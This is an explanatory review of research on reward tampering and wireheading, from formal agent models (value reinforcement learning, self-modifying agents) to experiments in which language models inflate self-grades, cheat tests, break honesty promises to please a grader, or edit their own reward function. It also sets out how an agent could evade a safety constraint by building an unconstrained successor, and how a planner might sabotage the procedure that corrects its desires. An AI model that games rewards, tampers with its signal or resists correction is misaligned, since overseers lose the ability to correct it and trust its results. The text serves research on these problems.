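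One remedy is to make the reward function depend on the whole history of actions and observations, including any steps the agent took to tamper. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. This result is of little practical use, because designers who knew the right policy could program it directly.

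The other remedy comes from Hibbard, who based utility on the agent's model of the world. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the reward function reads the agent's belief state. This is a summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to predict what it will see next. In the grid, if the agent tries to add a fifth fake object, all the fakes vanish and its vision clears. An agent trained to predict its observations therefore has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even while the fakes hide them. A reward function that reads those beliefs could then count the real diamonds.

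If the fakes were permanent, this training would give the agent no reason to remember the real diamonds. The method works only if some possible future observation would reveal how the task is really going.

The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and their format can change. Suppose a predictive model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its predictive model from changing. Planning as if the present model will stay in use removes this incentive.

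VRL has the same problem because its candidate utility functions take the agent's representation of the state as input. If retraining changes that representation, a candidate can assign high utility to different things without any new evidence about what the principal wants.

### Rewriting the goal

An agent that can modify its own program could change its goal. Everitt and Hutter left this problem to a companion paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In its model, each action combines an ordinary move with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The model deliberately gives the agent more control over itself than a real agent could have, so an agent that declines to use this control should also decline when it has less.

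The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and the paper compares three designs. For illustration, suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that by its original utility function the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying.

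| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the new utility function. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that function, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the switch because it does not realise that switching would change how it plays, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its original utility function.

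The paper proves that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, so an agent could still choose another optimal policy that does modify itself. The proof assumes that modifications affect neither what the agent observes nor how the utility function scores the result. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent could still alter the program that displays the board, since the theorem does not protect the observations that go into the utility function.

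### Current-reward-function optimisation

The 2021 paper applies the same idea to agents with a reward function that people can update. Its current-reward-function optimisation is the stationary design from the 2018 report under a new name. If R_t is the reward function in force at step t, a standard agent maximises the sum of R_t(s_t) over future steps, so it can gain by changing R_t. An agent with the stationary design instead maximises, at step k, the sum of R_k(s_t) over future steps. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function.

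In the version of the grid where the agent can edit its reward function, one tile holds the reward for rocks and another holds the reward for diamonds. Each reward switches between -1 and 1 when the agent stands on its tile. A standard agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. An agent that optimises its current reward function leaves the tiles alone.

Everitt and colleagues do not recommend one version of this design for all purposes, because an agent that foresees changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, while an agent that ignores them lets people correct it. The choice of training algorithm may unintentionally determine which kind of agent results. They cite results suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore such changes, and that some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, tend to produce agents that account for them.

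The realistic agent of 2016 is a poor value learner because it foresees such changes. If learning would replace its utility function, it prefers to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. Armstrong had described the general difficulty in 2015, which is that an agent with no values would have no motivation to do anything, including learn, but most starting values would lead it to resist further changes. The 2016 paper adds a similar worry about exploration. Designers often make an agent try random actions to discover more about its environment, and a realistic agent may remove this feature because random actions lower its expected utility.

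To avoid this conflict, Everitt and Hutter designed the CP-VRL agent to judge outcomes by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the evidence.

### Whether a successor inherits the constraint

A realistic agent preserves its utility function because a later self with the same function will score higher on it. This argument does not apply to the VRL constraint. The constraint only removes options, so an agent that could drop it might gain by doing so.

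Suppose the CP-VRL agent acts over many steps and must pass the CP test at each one. It expects an average reward of 0.6 per step from honest play and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so honest play is worth 0.6/(1 - 0.99) = 60. It could instead spend one step, for a reward of 0, writing a copy of itself without the constraint and handing control to that copy. The copy would fix the sensor at 1 and receive 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.99/(1 - 0.99) = 99. As long as some candidate utility function fits these rewards, the agent values them as if they were honest.

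Writing the copy does not affect the sensor, so B and C still give the same prediction for the next reward and the action passes. The copy tampers with the sensor later, and it is not subject to the test. The agent could achieve the same result by editing C instead. Moving all the weight to u₂ would also leave the next reward unaffected, so the edit would pass, and from then on losing with the sensor fixed at 1 would pass too.

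A test that covers the whole future would block this route if the agent could foresee what its successor will do. B would then include the successor's tampering, and the plan to build it would fail the test. But the agent might have to predict a program more capable than itself. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), traditional models of rational action assume an agent that can model its environment in every detail and does not need to reason about itself. The VRL agent fits this description because B has to supply a probability for every reward in every state that might follow. An agent that has to model its own successors in B will predict some of them wrongly, and a plan to build a successor that it wrongly expects to be honest will pass the test.

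Designers could forbid the agent to change its program or build other agents. The 2016 paper on self-modification points out that some changes are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. A rule that allows only these changes may be difficult to write. Alternatively, designers could have the agent judge its successors by its present beliefs about the utility function. In the chess example, the agent would then value a copy that loses every game with its sensor fixed at 1 at -1/3 per game, so it would have no reason to build it. However, this is the stationary design again, and an agent of this kind that foresees its own learning may build a successor that cannot learn. Everitt and Hutter list combining the CP-VRL agent with their results on self-modification as an open question.

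## Do trained agents pursue their reward?

Without the CP constraint, a VRL agent values an action by the reward it expects to observe, so it tampers with its reward signal whenever doing so yields the highest expected reward. Many trained systems contain no formula that values actions this way. Their designers adjust a neural network after each reward, and the network may end up pursuing something other than reward. If trained agents do not pursue reward, they lack the incentive that the CP constraint is meant to remove.

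### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become the agent's goal. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. While the robot works, its network processes information about the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. When the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no tendency to seek button presses, because no reward has strengthened one.

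Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The U-VRL agent fits this definition because it would rather lose and observe a reward of 1 than win and observe a reward of -1. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser too, but he does not think real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

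The difference matters for how an agent comes to tamper. In the earlier chess example, honest play was worth 0.6 and a reliable alteration of the sensor was worth 1. A planner that knows this will tamper in its first game. Now suppose that a policy gradient trains the agent, and that the agent tampers with probability p. The average push towards tampering is proportional to

p × (1 - p) × (1 - 0.6).

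This is 0.1 if p is 1/2, but only 0.0000004 if p is one in a million, and 0 if the agent never tampers. Such an agent can therefore learn to tamper only after it has already done so. Each success then makes the next more likely, even if the agent has no concept of reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal, and evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

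Turner expects a capable robot that cares about rubbish to leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. The realistic agent in the 2016 paper on self-modification kept its utility function for the same reason. The argument requires the robot to acquire the right goal before it first presses the button, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until then. In a 2023 note, he limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world.

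Turner applied the objection to VRL in a comment on Demski's forum post distinguishing the easy and hard problems of wireheading. He guessed that the key claims of both Dewey's paper on value learning and the VRL paper were almost entirely wrong. He objected especially to Dewey's statement that reinforcement learners maximise expected reward "by definition". Everitt and Hutter do define their agents this way, so the objection doesn't invalidate their theorem, but it does call into question the theorem's relevance to the agents that people train.

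Demski agreed that seizing reward is not part of the definition of a reinforcement learner. But he argued that no feedback can count against a system that has learned to model the reward process itself, because that model predicts the rewards at least as well as any other. Turner replied that the order of learning matters. If an agent's values form before it finds out about its training, later updates may be too weak to redirect them. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence, because he suspected that a network contains all the competing hypotheses from the start. He also defended formal models of what an agent should learn. Without them, designers might train an agent on examples of leaving its circuits alone and not notice that it remains free to manipulate people.

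### Learners that plan with a model

VRL agents plan, so model-based learners are a closer comparison than the policies Turner had in mind. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent that learns a model of the world and a model of its own rewards, then uses both to choose actions with high predicted reward. The agent observes only the rewards it receives, so it cannot use the true reward function to evaluate a hypothetical plan.

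Byrnes divides this agent into a planner with desires and a simple procedure that edits those desires whenever a reward differs from the prediction. The whole system is built to maximise reward, but the planner pursues its desires, which are about things in its model of the world. The reward signal may become one of those things. Byrnes calls a desire for more reward, other things being equal, a weak wireheading drive, and a desire for nothing but reward a strong one. He thinks weak drives are more likely, because food, friendship and other things also get credit for rewards.

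Whether an agent comes to value its reward signal depends partly on what it learns first. Suppose that sweets bring a reward of 1, and that the agent predicts reward by adding up the weights of the concepts it has in mind, then adjusts those weights after each prediction error. If the agent knows only about sweets, their weight rises to 1 and the errors stop. If it then discovers that sweets work by triggering a reward signal, the concept of that signal starts with a weight of 0 and stays there, because there is no error left to correct. If the agent had known both concepts from the start and learned about them at the same rate, each would have ended with a weight of 1/2, and the agent would have wanted the signal even without the sweets.

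Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers". Timing can also keep an agent from valuing the reward signal, since credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward and not to the signal itself. He concludes that a robot with a remote-controlled reward button might or might not want to grab the remote.

The planner could also interfere with its reward to keep its current desires, even if it doesn't want reward. If it understands that the editing procedure may change those desires, it has a reason to sabotage the procedure. Byrnes expects this sabotage by default unless the planner comes to approve of being edited.

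### The argument that the reward itself becomes the goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment. If people send the agent a large reward to show that they like something about the world, it has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has an incentive to take control of its reward.

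This is the problem that u_RL, the utility function equal to the observed reward, creates for VRL. Suppose that u_RL has a probability of 1% and the intended utility function 99%. If taking over the signal raises u_RL by 1 and lowers the intended utility by x, the agent gains whenever

0.01 × 1 > 0.99 × x,

which means whenever x is below about 0.01. Even a small weight on u_RL can therefore make tampering worthwhile if it hardly disturbs the task.

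Cohen and colleagues disagree with Turner about what reward does inside the agent. Cohen and colleagues treat reward as data about a goal, so any explanation that fits all the data remains possible. Turner holds that reward strengthens existing habits of thought, so it does not strengthen an explanation that has never guided the agent's behaviour, even if that explanation fits the data. The order of learning is irrelevant to an ideal Bayesian agent but can be decisive for the kind of agent Byrnes describes. The conclusion of Cohen and colleagues also depends on the agent being advanced enough to consider the reward itself as a possible goal and to plan for it, and they present the conclusion as following only from "a few assumptions".

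In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws his argument that early training cannot produce reward-seeking because the agent does not yet know about reward. A language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

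In the same essay, Turner separates reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to do well on a task. He argues that nearly all examples of "reward hacking" by language models are specification gaming, and so do not show that the models have reward as a goal. The term "reward hacking" is ambiguous. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives one definition as undesired behaviour that scores highly under the reward function used in training. A model's behaviour can meet that definition even if none of the model's goals involve reward.

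One reply to Turner's essay questioned whether the distinction matters outside the rare situations where a system can overwrite its own reward, which are the situations VRL was designed for. Another reply argued that designers who expect a true reward optimiser should put more effort into securing the reward function.

### A planner that took control of its signal

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements several relatives of AIXI as interactive programs in a web browser. It includes an early demonstration of wireheading, in which a Bayesian agent built to plan for reward searches a small grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, far more than the dispenser can give.

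The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally until the second tile comes within that range, then stops searching and goes straight to it. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser and presents the demonstration as an illustration of this. The demonstration confirms that this kind of planner will tamper with its reward when it can foresee the result, but it cannot show whether training produces such planners.

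### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested two trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used a policy gradient method, the kind that Turner's essay covers.

Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. When Llama's grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with outside rewards.

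Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries when the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. More than half of the inflation was present without any incentive, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where right answers are clearer, inflation under self-graded reward was only about 0.20. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and wirehead at the same time.

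High grades brought high rewards, so the training algorithm made high grades more likely. This could explain the results even if the model did not plan for reward. A model that understood how grades affected reward, and pursued reward, would have behaved the same way, so the three conditions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Agents that tamper and get less reward

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents tampered even though this reduced their reward. They had to solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They received reward for solving the puzzle and for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. An agent's total need, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

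The reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to

D at the start - D at the end,

which can never exceed 0.75. The tampering action resets all three needs to 0. Used at the start, it collects the full 0.75 at once. The needs then grow again, and later resets only win back the reward that the agent lost while they were growing.

An agent that fails the puzzle can therefore earn at most 0.75. When the tampering action was available, the best solutions the study checked earned a discounted reward of at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. A planner that maximized reward would tamper once or twice and then solve the puzzle.

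Agents trained with PPO did not do this. In the door puzzle, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the tampering action and only 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, success fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. When replayed, the trained agents from the door puzzle earned only about 0.7.

The agents chose almost randomly among the seven available actions. When the needs grew slowly, they chose the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance, so they had not simply learned to overuse it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* concludes that the agents failed to learn the task because of a fault in the learning process, not because of what the reward favours. In one version of the door puzzle, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset raised successful runs from 1 in 20 to 20 in 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised them only to 3 in 20. The results come from two small puzzles and one learning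 algorithm, and 9 of the study's 23 preregistered hypotheses failed.

### Habit or pursuit

Corrupted reward can also teach a model to break a rule it has learned. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on two other evaluations.

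Versions of the model that had first learned a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, received the same training. They also learned to cheat on coding tasks, but they still cheated less often than the original model on short writing tasks. This suggests that the training built a habit tied partly to the kind of task, but it does not establish that the models wanted reward.

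To distinguish habit from pursuit, researchers can change what a model believes about its reward while keeping its training history the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. A model that follows the grader will favour finishing the task after training on the first set and honesty after training on the second.

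The table shows how often intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise to be honest. They could complete their coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
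| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies had received the same reinforcement learning, so a fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain the difference. In a separate test with gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of gpt-oss-20b, training the model to cheat increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence that training can produce reward-seeking than any count of how often models cheat. But it is not evidence of wireheading, because the models did what they believed the grader would reward and did not interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else. The o3 results come from unfinished versions of the model, and the tendency to seek reward varied between tests.

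Language models have tampered with the reward mechanism itself, but rarely. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to change their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. Turner counts 8 trials out of 33,000 in which they did so, and takes this as support for his view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives more weight to the behaviour appearing at all, and notes that neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. It also cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

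A similar caution applies to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which uses a coding environment where a model can alter its own evaluation. The paper describes the environment as a way to make reward hacking easy to observe, not as a typical system. It also points out that designers can usually prevent this tampering more simply by restricting the model's permissions.

### What the constraint could do for a trained agent

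The CP constraint addresses planning, because its theorem is about how an agent ranks actions by expected value. AIXIjs contains an agent that plans this way. If the agent's beliefs B included the effect of the second tile, and C described what the designer wanted, moving to that tile would violate the constraint.

An agent trained by reinforcement alone has no reward forecast to check against the constraint. Its policy network maps situations to actions, and need not contain anything that corresponds to B or C. If designers supplied both separately, they could use the constraint to block actions during training, and the agent would never receive the corrupted rewards that B predicted. The runs without a reset action in *Satisfied, Not Solving* suggest how much blocking these actions might help. But corrupted rewards that B did not predict would still reinforce the behaviour that produced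 them.

The constraint also does not prevent all planning for reward. When o3 broke its promise in order to please the grader, nothing distorted the grader's verdict on its way to the model. If designers treated that grader as the principal, B and C would agree and the constraint would allow the action. VRL assumes that the principal's verdict is right, so it does not protect against a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

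The only VRL agent in this literature is the one in Everitt and Hutter's toy simulation, although there may be others in obscure or unpublished work. Aslanides does not list one among his agents, even though his thesis cites the VRL paper and Hutter was one of its supervisors. The later experiments on tampering use ordinary reinforcement learners. Uesato and colleagues trained neural networks with decoupled approval, a related method, but it changes the feedback and does not compare B with C.

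Building a VRL agent with today's methods would require two separate reward predictors, B and C. A model-based learner like the one Byrnes describes already has a model of its observed rewards, which could serve as B. Its desires cannot serve as C, because the editing procedure trains them to match those same rewards. Designers would have to train C separately, on rewards from trusted states. No experiment has tested whether a learned B and C would agree closely enough for the constraint to permit any actions.
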